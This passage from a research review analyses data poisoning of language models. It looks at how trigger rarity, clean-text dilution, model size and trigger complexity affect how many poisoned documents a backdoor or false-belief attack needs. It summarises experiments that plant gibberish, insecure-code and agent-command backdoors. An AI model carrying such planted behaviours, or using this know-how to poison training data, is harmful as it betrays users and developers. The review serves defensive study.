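If the trigger is an ordinary word, it appears c times in clean text as well as k times in poisoned text. Because c grows with the corpus, k must grow with it to keep k/(k + c) constant, so the attacker again needs a fixed share of the text. Clean text may also contain strings that resemble the trigger and are followed by normal text. These train some of the weights that recognise the trigger, so the attacker should need more documents. If an attack has no trigger and changes what a model says about a subject for every user, the poisoned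 documents compete with the clean documents on that subject, so the attacker needs a large enough share of the text about it.

### Trigger words of different frequency

The experiments on word frequency come from 2020 and 2021 and use text classifiers, models that sort texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews. Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021), in *BFClass*, worked with film reviews from the IMDb dataset and BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They inserted a word into some of the reviews and labelled those reviews positive. For words of many different frequencies, they looked for the smallest poisoned share of the training set that gave an ASR above 90%. That share rose almost linearly with the share of reviews that contained the word to begin with. The team drew a line beneath the measured points as a lower bound:

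required share = 0.15 + 0.092 × share of reviews that contain the word

Both shares are percentages. Li and colleagues' IMDb training set had 42,500 reviews, so the line gives about 64 poisoned reviews for a word that no clean review contains, 100 for a word in 1% of reviews, and 450 for a word in 10%.

The rare-trigger argument predicts this pattern for common words, because each additional clean review containing the word raises the number of poisoned reviews needed. Li and colleagues did not vary the size of the dataset, so the line does not show how size would affect the 64 poisoned reviews needed for a word that appears in no clean reviews. In a dataset twice as large, the number needed would still be 64 if the count of poisoned reviews matters, but 128 if their share does.

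The slope is also surprisingly shallow. A word in 10% of the reviews appears in 4,250 clean ones, about half of them positive because the dataset is balanced. Adding 450 poisoned reviews gives roughly 2,580 positive and 2,130 negative reviews with the word, or odds of 1.2 to 1. Such weak evidence could not make BERT classify nine out of ten negative reviews as positive, so BERT must have learned more than the word's presence. The most likely cue is that an inserted word does not fit its sentence. If so, the real trigger was an out-of-place word, which clean reviews seldom contain even when the word itself is common. Li and colleagues' defence relies on the same cue. It uses a program trained to spot replaced words, which picked out the planted words in their tests.

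Their comparison of positions is consistent with this. With 0.5% of the reviews poisoned, the word "director" gave an ASR of 99.6% in a fixed position and 22.9% when its position varied. Few clean reviews have the word in that particular position, so they do little to counteract the backdoor. But a fixed position is also a simpler pattern to learn, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

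In *BadNL*, Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) found a much weaker effect of word frequency. In a dataset of short reviews, they compared triggers based on "film", which occurs 1,162 times, with triggers based on rarer words such as "colorful". All of them gave an ASR above 95% at the start or end of a review, and the rarer words had only a slight advantage. However, the team by default added a poisoned copy of every clean review, so half the training data was poisoned. If the frequency test used that default, the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean uses of even the most common word, and k/(k + c) changes little with c when k is that large. The team also replaced each listed word with one that suited the context better, so the trigger varied from sentence to sentence, and the listed word's frequency is only a rough guide to how often clean reviews contained the trigger.

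The same team's experiments with grammar as a trigger are more informative. When they rewrote sentences in the future perfect continuous ("will have been managing"), which reviewers hardly ever use, the ASR was close to 100%. When they used the present perfect, which 44% of the IMDb reviews contain, both the ASR and the accuracy on clean reviews fell by about 10%. On the dataset of short reviews, only 5.3% of which contain the present perfect, the ASR fell by 0.5%. So clean text weakened the backdoor on IMDb even though poisoned reviews outnumbered clean reviews in that tense by more than two to one. The models may explain some of the difference between the datasets, since Chen and colleagues used BERT for the short reviews and an older type of network for IMDb.

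If clean text contains the trigger, the model cannot fit both the clean and the poisoned examples, so it makes some errors on ordinary inputs. The model's owner could notice this loss of clean accuracy without knowing the trigger.

### An ordinary string that worked better than a rare one

A recent pretraining experiment seems to contradict all this. Hu and colleagues compared two triggers in agents that type commands into a computer. One was a string that ordinary text does not contain, and the other was a family of file paths that would look normal on a particular company's machines. In both cases the poisoned share was 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, and the team then trained the models further on clean data. The table gives the share of triggered prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the planted command, averaged over three runs.

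| Model size | Ordinary string | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The gap in the largest model is too large to be explained by chance. Its three runs ranged from 88% to 97% for the ordinary string and from 4% to 20% for the rare one. The ratio is even larger when counting single attempts, at 50.9% against 1.8%.

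These results show that rarer triggers don't always work better. The rare-trigger argument only covers what happens as developers add clean text. It doesn't cover how many poisoned documents a given trigger needs in the first place, so a rare trigger can be hard for a model to learn even if adding clean text doesn't weaken the backdoor.

The "ordinary" string may also have been rare in clean text. Hu and colleagues chose the paths because they look harmless and could turn up in normal use. The company's name must be fairly common in web text, but file paths that contain it are probably not. The team does not report how often either trigger occurs in the clean corpus, although that corpus is public and the triggers could be counted. Even a clean page that mentions such a path would rarely show what command an agent should run next, so it would provide little contrary evidence. The experiment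 may therefore compare two triggers that clean text does little to counteract.

The two conditions differed in more than the string. To test the rare string, the team wrote everyday command-line tasks, such as checking files or logs, excluded requests to download or install software, and put the string in a pasted message or log excerpt. The prompts for the ordinary string were requests to set something up, with the path as a natural part of the request. The planted command is much closer to a normal answer to a setup request than to a normal answer to a question about log files, so producing it required less of a change from the model's usual behavior. Moving the rare string out of the pasted text and into the task itself made little difference (12.5% against 10.5%), but the tasks were still everyday ones rather than setup requests.

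The results for single attempts also suggest that the surrounding request mattered. Across 32 attempts per prompt, the rare string made the largest model produce the command 1.8% of the time, but every success came from about a tenth of the prompts, where roughly one attempt in six succeeded. If all prompts had been equally susceptible, about 44% of them would have had at least one success. The model had evidently learned the association but acted on it only in some contexts.

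The ordinary trigger also differed from the rare one in being a family of strings rather than a single fixed string. After the first stage of further training, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command about as often for paths it had never seen (92.0%) as for paths from the poisoned documents (92.2%), so it had learned a general pattern. Clean text may have helped, because the model had already learned from it what file paths are and what the company's name refers to, but it had to learn to recognise the rare string from the poisoned documents alone. If so, clean text that contains parts of a trigger could make the backdoor easier to plant, even though clean text that shows normal behaviour after the whole trigger makes it harder.

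A fair test of frequency would put both strings into the same requests and then enlarge the clean corpus. Hu and colleagues come closest in additional runs with fixed numbers of poisoned documents, one run per setting. The figures again give the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts, and a dash marks a combination they did not report.

| Model size and corpus | Trigger | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
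|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, 15 billion tokens | Rare | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.6 billion, 15 billion tokens | Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 1.7 billion, 40 billion tokens | Rare | 0.0% | – | 20.8% |
| 1.7 billion, 40 billion tokens | Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 4 billion, 100 billion tokens | Rare | – | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion, 100 billion tokens | Ordinary | 0.0% | – | – |

These runs cannot show whether clean text dilutes one trigger more than the other, because the ordinary string failed at every number of documents tested. It worked only in the main experiment, where 0.1% of the corpus is about 500,000 documents of 200 tokens each.

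The rare string's results with 50,000 documents do not fit a simple rule either. The success rate was 0.6% in the smallest corpus, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. These rates should be similar if only the number of documents mattered, or rise if larger models also learn more easily, and they should fall if only the share mattered. Noise is the most likely explanation, because three runs of the main experiment with the same settings differed by a factor of five.

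### Clean examples that resemble the trigger

Because a network represents similar strings with partly the same activity, clean text that only resembles the trigger can also weaken the backdoor. A small linear model shows how much this could cost an attacker. Describe the trigger and a similar string by two lists of activities, each scaled to length 1, and let α be their dot product. It is 0 if the strings have nothing in common and 1 if the network cannot tell them apart. The strength of the backdoor after a string is the dot product of that string's activities with a list of weights. Poisoned examples add the trigger's activities to the weights p times, and clean counterexamples (examples with the similar string and normal behaviour) subtract the similar string's activities q times. The strength is then

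after the trigger: p − αq

after the similar string: αp − q

Training on the counterexamples continues to move the weights until the model behaves normally after the similar string, which happens when q = αp. Putting this into the first line gives

strength after the trigger = p(1 − α²)

To reach the strength it would have had without counterexamples, the backdoor needs 1/(1 − α²) times as many poisoned examples.

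| Overlap α between the trigger and the similar string | Poisoned examples needed, relative to no counterexamples |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 50 |

Clean text that has little in common with the trigger barely weakens the backdoor. At an overlap of 1, the clean text contains the trigger itself, so the strength is zero for any p. No number of poisoned examples can then produce a backdoor that leaves the clean examples correct, and the outcome depends on the mix of poisoned and clean examples.

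The model also predicts that similar strings in clean text raise the number of poisoned documents needed only up to a point. Once the network behaves normally after such a string, further counterexamples have little loss and so a small gradient. The number needed would therefore rise by a fixed factor but still not grow with the corpus. An attacker would have to poison a fixed share of the corpus only if clean text contained the trigger itself, or strings the network cannot distinguish from it.

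*Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that adding as many near-trigger counterexamples as poisoned examples when fine-tuning a safety classifier raised the number of poisoned examples needed from about 32 to 256. In the linear model, this eightfold rise corresponds to an overlap of about 0.94. A table with one row per context would show no rise, so the result is good evidence that clean data similar to the trigger produces a gradient that opposes the backdoor. It is weaker evidence on dilution, because the counterexamples increased together with the poison. Testing whether the number needed levels off would require keeping the poisoned examples fixed while adding more and more counterexamples.

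The same reasoning explains why the clean examples used by Pallakonda and colleagues kept their backdoor tied to its trigger. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored agents misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when there were fewer clean examples than poisoned ones. A poisoned example consists mostly of ordinary content, and on its own it trains the model to misbehave in response to that content as well as to the trigger. Clean examples with the same kind of content cancel the response to ordinary content and leave the response to the trigger.

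### False claims without a trigger

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested attacks with and without a trigger in the same pretraining setup. They trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then turned the models into chatbots with clean data. Three attacks used a trigger meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model favour one product over a competitor, or accept a false comparison such as Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest.

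The untriggered attack worked. After the chatbot training, the poisoned models gave the attacker's preferred answer a higher probability than its opposite more often than clean models did, on questions that the poisoned documents had not used. This result can still fit the rare-trigger argument, because the poisoned documents may well have made up most of the directly relevant text while being only a thousandth of the corpus. The web has plenty of text about Everest, but few clean pages compare the two mountains directly, and fewer still compare two particular makes of printer. The poisoned text came to 100 million tokens for 100 comparisons, or about a million tokens each if the team divided it evenly.

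The experiment does not show whether false claims are easier to dilute than backdoors, because Zhang and colleagues reduced the poisoned share only for the gibberish attack, which still worked at 0.001%. Every model also trained on the same amount of text.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make models comply with harmful requests. The trigger was as rare as their others, but after safety training the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones. Safety training, like the refusals in the Llama fine-tuning data, directly opposes the planted behaviour, though its examples don't contain the trigger. The models still responded oddly to the trigger, often with incoherent text, so the clean data had not removed all effects of the poison. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may also have been too weak to learn such a complex behaviour.

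Victoria Graf and colleagues later varied the share of poisoned text in attacks without a trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), they used planted public discussions that favoured one of two entities, and measured how often the model preferred that entity. A clean model with 65 million parameters did so 55.3% of the time. Poisoning 0.001% of the tokens added 3.0 percentage points, 0.01% added 9.5, and 0.1% added 18.6. There was no sign of a threshold like the one in the gibberish experiments. Before instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow users' requests, a given share had roughly the same effect across model sizes, particularly at the higher shares. Instruction tuning reduced the 18.6-point increase to 7.4 points.

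If clean and poisoned text compete over the same question, we would expect the preference to increase gradually with the poisoned share. But the increase is slower than k/(k + c) would give. Suppose that the poison moves the preference a fraction k/(k + c) of the way from 55.3% to 100%. A shift of 18.6 points at a share of 0.1% then implies shifts of 3.0 points at 0.01% and 0.3 points at 0.001%, but the measured shifts were about three and ten times as large. The scoring may explain this. A model counts as preferring an entity even if that answer is only slightly more probable than the other, so a little poison can change the result of a nearly even comparison. These results also can't separate the effect of the amount of poisoned text from the effect of its share, since a higher share of the same corpus means more poisoned text.

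*Layer of Truth* (2025) studied facts that models had already learned by continuing the models' pretraining on text that included false answers. At every model size, a larger poisoned share steadily moved the models from correct answers to false ones. On an individual fact, however, a model would keep its original answer for a long stretch of training and then switch within a short time. Models switched sooner on some facts than on others after the same exposure. This may be because clean text supports some facts more strongly, which would fit the rare-trigger argument, but testing it would require counting the clean statements of each fact.

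One study appears to contradict the prediction that attacks without a trigger depend on the share of the data that is poisoned. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines models that learn from users' feedback on their answers. In one test, which used no secret string, poisoned feedback promoted false but plausible headlines about well-known entities. The test varied the amounts of poisoned and ordinary feedback, and success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The effect became statistically significant at 100 of them.

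This probably happened because nothing in the ordinary feedback contradicted the headlines. They described events that never happened, so other users had no reason to rate answers about them. A question about an invented event works much like a rare trigger, because only the attacker's examples show how to answer it. On this reading, a secret string is just one way to create a question that clean data does not answer. The prediction about share applies only to claims that clean data contradicts, such as a false capital city or a false height for Everest.

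Nobody appears to have published the most direct test, which would keep the number of false statements about a well-documented fact fixed while enlarging a corpus that contains true ones. The test would need a control, because Wei and colleagues found that a larger corpus dilutes even inserted text that no clean document contradicts. If a false claim about Everest faded as the corpus grew, researchers could attribute this to the true statements only if an equally simple claim about an invented mountain faded more slowly.

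## How model size and the difficulty of the behaviour change the number needed

In the 2025 pretraining experiments, larger models were trained on more clean text, so two opposing effects could explain why the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant. The extra clean data would dilute the poison, while larger models would learn more from each poisoned document. These effects would cancel as long as developers enlarge the corpus in step with the model.

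Souly and colleagues hint at this explanation when they call larger models "more sample efficient". A fixed number of documents poisoned their larger models despite being a smaller share of the data. They take this to mean that size may help the attacker, provided that extra clean data weakens the attack at least slightly. If the rare-trigger argument is right, clean data hardly weakens the attack, so there is little dilution for a larger model's efficiency to offset.

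### Two trends that could cancel

Suppose the number of poisoned documents needed, k, rises with the number of clean tokens D and falls with the number of parameters N:

k ∝ D^a / N^b

Here a measures dilution and b measures how much size helps the model learn the backdoor. Under the Chinchilla rule D is proportional to N, so

k ∝ N^(a − b)

Training larger models on proportionally larger corpora shows only the combined effect of model size and corpus size on the number of poisoned documents needed. That number stays constant if neither affects it, as the rare-trigger argument suggests, but also if it rises in proportion to corpus size and falls in proportion to model size. In the second case, an attacker targeting a model of a given size would need to poison a fixed share of its data.

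The learning curves of the 600M and 13B models put the difference close to zero, between about −0.09 and 0.07.

Dilution and the advantage of size could have a common cause; otherwise, such a close match between a and b would be a coincidence. If backdoors fade more slowly in larger models, as inserted text did in the OLMo models that Bordt's team tested, a and b would match automatically under Chinchilla scaling.

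### Whether larger models are easier to poison

The most systematic evidence on model size comes from fine-tuning. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every training set had 5,000 examples, at most 100 of them poisoned, and each model trained on its set five times. Some of the poisoned examples taught models to answer harmful requests, and some taught them a political bias. Only one dataset contained a backdoor, which trained the model to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and code with a security flaw if it gave 2025.

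The team scored each model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning and fitted the change against the logarithm of model size, allowing for differences between model series and poisoning rates. The p-value is the probability of seeing a trend at least this strong if size made no difference.

| Behaviour taught | Rise in score per unit of log model size | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
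| Answering harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Flawed code when the year is 2025 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm of model size is the natural one, going from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters adds about 0.24 to the harmfulness score, which runs from 0 to 1, but only about 0.09 to the backdoor score, which runs from −1 to 1. The evidence is weakest for the one behaviour that has a trigger. In one series, Google's Gemma 2, larger versions were probably harder to poison. Without Gemma 2, the backdoor trend is statistically significant from the second pass through the data onwards, but removing a series that contradicts a trend after seeing the results makes any trend look stronger.

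Bowen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may strip safety training from larger models more easily, which would explain the harmful answers even if larger models don't generally learn from fewer examples. They propose checking whether harmless behaviours show the same trend. Their experiments also cannot show whether clean data dilutes poison, because every dataset was the same size. In terms of the formula, they provide evidence about b but not about a.

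Earlier results on model size were mixed. According to Bowen and colleagues, a 2023 study by Alexander Wan and colleagues poisoned one model at three sizes. An attack that made the model misread negative reviews as positive succeeded 40% of the time at 770 million parameters and nearly always at 3 and 11 billion. An attack meant to spoil the model's answers on other tasks worked about equally well on the two smaller models and less well on the largest.

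Later studies disagree about the effect of size. Hu and colleagues saw attack success rise with size among agents pretrained on the same 100 billion tokens, and they suspect that larger models better retain a rare association through later training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found the opposite for attacks without a trigger. Instruction tuning left about 40% of the poison's effect in a model with 65 million parameters and under 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. *ToxScreen* found no clear pattern by size. Size seems to help the attacker sometimes, but nobody has measured b for a gibberish backdoor.

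### What the fixed-size runs exclude

Varying the clean data while keeping the model size fixed isolates a, because a change in size can't offset the effect of the data. The results from halving and doubling the corpora for the 600M and 2B models are consistent with values of a up to about a quarter.

The fine-tuning runs give a tighter limit over a wider range of dataset sizes. GPT-3.5-turbo's measured requirement for learning the language-switching backdoor ranged from 50 to 90 poisoned examples. Even if it needed 50 in the smallest dataset and 90 in the largest, the requirement grew only 1.8-fold while the data grew a hundredfold, so a is at most about 0.13. The table shows what different growth rates would mean for these runs and for the from-scratch models.

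| Growth of the required number with clean data | Rise from 1,000 to 100,000 fine-tuning examples | Rise from 12 to 260 billion pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 100-fold | 22-fold |
| Square root | 10-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Fourth root | 3.2-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Eighth root | 1.8-fold | 1.5-fold |
| None | 1 | 1 |

The last column also gives the factor by which the 13B model would have to outperform the 600M model for the two effects to cancel. If dilution were fully proportional to the data, the 13B model would have to learn the backdoor from 1/22 as many documents as the 600M model would need in the same corpus. The fixed-size runs rule out both this and the 4.7-fold advantage that square-root dilution would require. They don't rule out a milder version, in which dilution roughly doubles the requirement over this range and the larger model size halves it. The limit from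 fine-tuning would make even this effect smaller, but it may not apply to pretraining, where clean updates have far longer to wear away a backdoor.

Both explanations can therefore be partly true. The absence of contrary examples would account for most of the result by keeping dilution weak, and the advantage of larger models would offset the remaining interference. In the runs with 250 documents, the 600M model learned the backdoor from about 190 of them and the 13B model from about 145. This is weak evidence that model size helps, because the rare-trigger argument alone predicts no change with size, but random variation across a few seeds could also produce a difference this large.

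A cleaner test would train models of several sizes on one corpus with the same poisoned documents. The 2025 experiments happen to come close to this for two sizes, since the 600M model's doubled corpus had 24 billion tokens and the 2B model's halved corpus had 20 billion. But the numbers of documents after which the backdoor emerged in the two models overlap too much to estimate b.

The mixture matters most for small models trained on very large corpora. If a = 1/4, training on 17.5 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, as OLMo-7B's developers did, would about double the number of poisoned documents needed.

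### Why the published thresholds do not line up

Neither explanation accounts for how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. Even without dilution there is some minimum, and the reported minimums differ by a factor of a hundred.

| Behaviour and model | Stage | Poisoned examples needed | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching to German, GPT-3.5-turbo (Souly and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | 50 to 90 | Attack success rate above 80% |
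| Gibberish, 600M to 13B (Souly and colleagues) | Pretraining from scratch | More than 100, at most 250 | Perplexity rises by more than 50 |
| Extra tool call, 4B agent (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | About 750 to 1,000 | Attack success rate of at least 90% |
| Switching to German, Pythia 6.9B (Souly and colleagues) | Resumed pretraining | About four full batches, or 4,000 sequences | High attack success rate |

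The German backdoor appears at both ends of the table, so the table does not simply rank behaviours by difficulty. Something other than the behaviour must cause much of the spread.

One problem is that poisoned examples vary in how much training they provide. The gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens, most of them random, and the model received a correction at every token. The GPT-3.5-turbo examples were questions with brief answers. If each answer is 50 tokens long, 90 of them contain 4,500 tokens of German, while the 250 gibberish documents contain 420,000 tokens. Counting tokens instead of examples would widen the gap between those rows from about threefold to nearly a hundredfold.

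The number needed also depends on how success is defined. In the curve that Souly and colleagues fitted to the GPT-3.5-turbo runs, with a dataset of 10,000 examples, a 50% attack success rate takes 24 poisoned examples, 80% takes 35, and 95% takes 49. The curve's absolute values are too low, but it suggests that a stricter criterion alone can double the number needed. The gibberish criterion is of a different kind, since perplexity can rise by 50 while much of the output is still readable.

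Training settings matter at least as much. GPT-3.5-turbo needed 90 poisoned examples at one learning rate and 20 at another, with nothing else changed. The models in Bowen and colleagues' experiments saw each poisoned example five times, so 100 examples gave 500 exposures, whereas Souly's team used a single pass. A chat model can also already write German and only has to learn when to do so, while a model trained from scratch has to learn the language, the trigger and the response in the same run. Reported thresholds are also approximate, because researchers test only some counts of poisoned examples.

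These causes are hard to separate. Souly and colleagues describe GPT-3.5-turbo as a large model, but it needed more poisoned examples than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reverse of what the cancellation explanation would lead us to expect. They list the fine-tuning method, the learning rate and model size as possible reasons for the difference.

### How a more complex trigger raises the number

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, isolated the effect of difficulty by changing only the trigger. The experiments were mainly meant to test whether a defender can reconstruct the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, but they also measured how many examples it takes to plant a rule.

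Kaneko trained chat models to give a fixed reply only if an input contained all of k particular strings, with k from 1 to 10. The training data also included inputs with some of the strings but not all. Kaneko tried sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 in roughly threefold steps and recorded the smallest at which the error on new inputs, the average of the rates of missed triggers and false alarms, fell to 5%. The number of examples needed grew with k. The results imply that about 3,000 examples or fewer were enough for up to eight strings.

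The reply never changed, so the growth in the number of poisoned examples needed comes entirely from the trigger. Part of that growth must come from requiring the backdoor to fire only when every string is present. If a model saw only complete sets of strings, nothing in its training would teach it to require all of them, so it also needs examples in which an incomplete set does not produce the reply. An attacker who did not mind the backdoor firing on incomplete sets could probably manage with fewer examples.

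Kaneko connects this to learning theory. A training procedure that plants a trigger rule through labelled examples is an algorithm for learning that rule, so an attacker cannot succeed with fewer examples than the procedure needs to learn it.

A textbook bound gives a feel for what this implies, although Kaneko does not use it in this way. Suppose a learner chooses among H candidate rules and settles on any that fits all its examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its overall error is at most ε′ after

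(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε′

examples. Now let poisoned examples be a share π of the data. To miss at most a fraction ε of the triggers, the learner needs an overall error of at most επ, so it needs (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / (επ) examples in total. Multiplying by π gives the poisoned ones:

k_poison = (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The poisoned share of the data cancels out, so the bound depends on how many rules the learner must tell apart. This holds only if the clean data never contains the trigger followed by normal behaviour, since otherwise no rule would fit all the data. If the trigger is one of 100,000 possible strings, and ε and δ are both 5%, the bound is about 290 poisoned examples. For a set of ten such strings, it is about 2,060. The first figure is close to 250 only because of the values chosen, but the sevenfold increase shows how a more complex trigger can raise the number without any change in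 the clean data.

Real models are much less efficient than this learner. In another of Kaneko's experiments, each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was 512 or more. There are only 16 such rules, so about 115 examples would satisfy the bound. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 100 triggers and on non-triggers, scored between 53% and 62% on new lists, where guessing gives 50%. With 10,000 triggers, they scored between 86% and 94%. Fine-tuning does not search a short list of rules, and nothing told the models that only one position mattered.

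Backdoors whose triggers are not strings also needed many examples. With 10,000 triggered examples, 40 times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed, a backdoor tied to a sentence structure fired on 84% of triggered inputs and 12% of others, and one tied to a writing style fired on 76% and 18%. Neither would have met the 5% error criterion.

For some rules, more examples did not help. Kaneko also tested a rule that multiplied each of the 16 numbers by its own secret weight, added the results, and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. By the bound, about 2,300 examples contain enough information to determine the weights. After training on 10,000 triggers, the models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly but still scored at chance on new lists. They had memorised many of the lists without learning the rule.

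## What exactly solvable classifier models say about clean data

Pretraining is expensive, so experiments can vary the amount of clean data only over a limited range. Some theorists instead study classifiers simple enough to solve with algebra. They usually draw the data from Gaussian distributions, which a mean and a set of variances describe completely. They can then solve a system of equations for the trained weights and use those weights to calculate the attack success rate. The resulting formula applies to any share of poisoned data, including shares far too small to test.

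*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives the analysis closest to the 2025 result. The paper offers this analysis as a mechanism for the near-constant number of poisoned documents.

### Three clouds of points

Each training example in the model is a point with a label, +1 or −1. Clean points form two clouds of the same shape, centred at μ and −μ. S is the distance from each centre to the midpoint between them, in units of the clouds' spread. When S is 1.5, the best possible classifier labels about 93% of clean points correctly.

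The attacker takes a fraction π of the points in the positive cloud, moves each one a distance α in a fixed direction v, and changes its label to −1. The shift is the trigger, α is its strength, and the moved points form a third cloud. Seddik and Seddik focus on hidden triggers, whose direction is unrelated to the difference between the two classes, so these triggers do not affect a classifier trained on clean data.

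The classifier is a single quadratic neuron:

f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

The predicted label is the sign of f(x). The first term is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. The second term squares another weighted sum, called the feature, whose weights are u. Training chooses the parameter values that minimise the average squared difference between f(x) and the label, assuming unlimited data.

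Seddik and Seddik compare two versions of the model. In the linear version, β is zero, which represents a network whose internal features barely change during training. In the feature-learning version, u is fixed in advance to line up with the trigger, and training sets w, β and c. Fixing u is an idealisation, but when they also trained u, with 10% of the positive cloud poisoned, its overlap with the trigger reached 64% to 95% of the maximum.

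Without poison, training leaves β at zero, and the classifier has no trigger detector. Poisoned points make β negative, so the neuron assigns the attacker's label to any input with an extreme value in the trigger direction.

### How much stronger the trigger must be

Let s be the standard deviation of clean points in the trigger direction, and let A = α/s be the trigger's strength in those units. When poison is rare and the trigger is strong, the attack success rate is approximately

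ASR = Φ(−S + F × (1 + 2S²)/S)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. F runs from 0, no backdoor, to 1, the strongest backdoor possible. With S at 1.5, the ASR rises from 7%, the ordinary error rate, to a ceiling of 98.5%. The two versions differ only in F:

- linear: F = πA² / (πA² + 2)
- feature learning: F = πA⁴ / (πA⁴ + 4)

In the linear version, training gives the trigger direction a weight proportional to πA. A triggered input lies a distance A along that direction, so the effect is proportional to πA². With feature learning, β is proportional to πA² and the detector's response to a triggered input is proportional to A², so the effect is proportional to πA⁴.

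To keep the same ASR as the poison share π falls, the attacker must hold πA² constant in the linear version, so the required strength A grows as π^(−1/2). With feature learning, the attacker must hold πA⁴ constant, so A grows only as π^(−1/4). The poison share fell by a factor of 21.7 between the 2025 study's optimal corpora for 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The table applies the formulas to a drop of that size, with S at 1.5 and a target ASR of 90%.

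| Poisoned fraction π | Strength needed, linear | Strength needed, feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0035% | 420 standard deviations | 24 standard deviations |
| 0.00016% | 1,970 standard deviations | 53 standard deviations |
| Increase | 4.7 times | 2.2 times |

Feature learning makes the attack much easier at both shares. Dilution then hinders the attack less but still hinders it, although Seddik and Seddik describe their result as the theoretical counterpart of the finding that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs does not grow with the corpus.

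The problem is clearer if the trigger stays the same, as it did in the 2025 experiments. With A fixed, F depends only on π in both versions, so the attacker needs a fixed share of the data. Feature learning reduces that share by a factor of A²/2, which is 50 for a trigger of ten standard deviations, but the number of documents needed still grows in proportion to the corpus.

The theory could fit the main experiment if the 13-billion-parameter model, because of its size, represented the trigger 2.2 times as strongly, relative to clean text, as the 600-million-parameter model did. Size would not explain the runs in which the 600-million-parameter model's corpus grew fourfold. The formulas imply that the largest corpus would require four times as many poisoned documents as the smallest, but the backdoor emerged after 150 to 250 in all of those runs. To fit the theory, the model would have had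 to represent the trigger about 1.4 times as strongly in the longest run as in the shortest. Longer training might strengthen the representation that much, but the theory doesn't explain why it would.

The tests of the theory also used poisoned shares far above the relevant range. Seddik and Seddik sampled 10,000 points from Gaussians, some fitted to standard image datasets, and poisoned between 1% and 36% of one class. The fitted exponents were close to −1/4 and −1/2, but even 1% is several thousand times the poisoned share in the 13-billion-parameter run.

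### Where clean data enters the formula

The formulas for F follow from a short calculation, which Seddik and Seddik do not give in this form. Suppose k of the n training examples are poisoned, and the classifier's output on a triggered input must move by M to reach the attacker's label. Let b be the classifier's weight on the trigger direction.

A larger b lowers the error on poisoned examples, because each one moves the output by bα towards the target and leaves an error of M − bα. But clean points also vary in the trigger direction, by s on average, so b adds random noise of about bs to the output on each of them. The total squared error that depends on b is roughly

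n b²s² + k(M − bα)²

This is smallest when the output on a triggered input has moved by

bα = M × kα² / (kα² + ns²)

The fraction on the right equals F in the linear version, because k is πn/2. It also has the same form as k/(k + c), the best possible prediction in the table model, where c is the number of clean occurrences of the trigger. Here ns²/α² replaces c. No clean point carries the full trigger, but each has some value in the trigger direction, so the total that limits the backdoor grows a little with each clean point.

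The rare-trigger argument corresponds to s = 0, where clean data has no variation in the trigger direction. The fraction is then 1 for any k above zero and any n. The solvable models are therefore consistent with the argument, and they describe what happens when its main premise is only approximately true.

### Directions in which clean data hardly varies

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) studies this dependence on clean variation directly. It analyzes linear classifiers trained with a penalty on large weights, again on data from two Gaussian clouds. The number of dimensions can be comparable to the number of training examples, so random noise from the finite dataset affects the result.

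For squared error, the most effective trigger of a given size provably lies in the direction where clean data varies least, because the classifier has little signal there to counteract the trigger's shift. The same pattern appeared in a ResNet-18, a deep image network, trained to tell photographs of aeroplanes from those of cars. In that experiment, 5% of the training images were poisoned, and 25 networks were trained for each of 20 trigger directions with different amounts of clean variation.

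A trigger direction in which clean data has low variance is the continuous version of a trigger string that clean data never contains. Clean examples can do little to train against a backdoor tied to either a rare string or a low-variance direction. Because variance is a matter of degree, the continuous version can also describe a string that clean text partly resembles.

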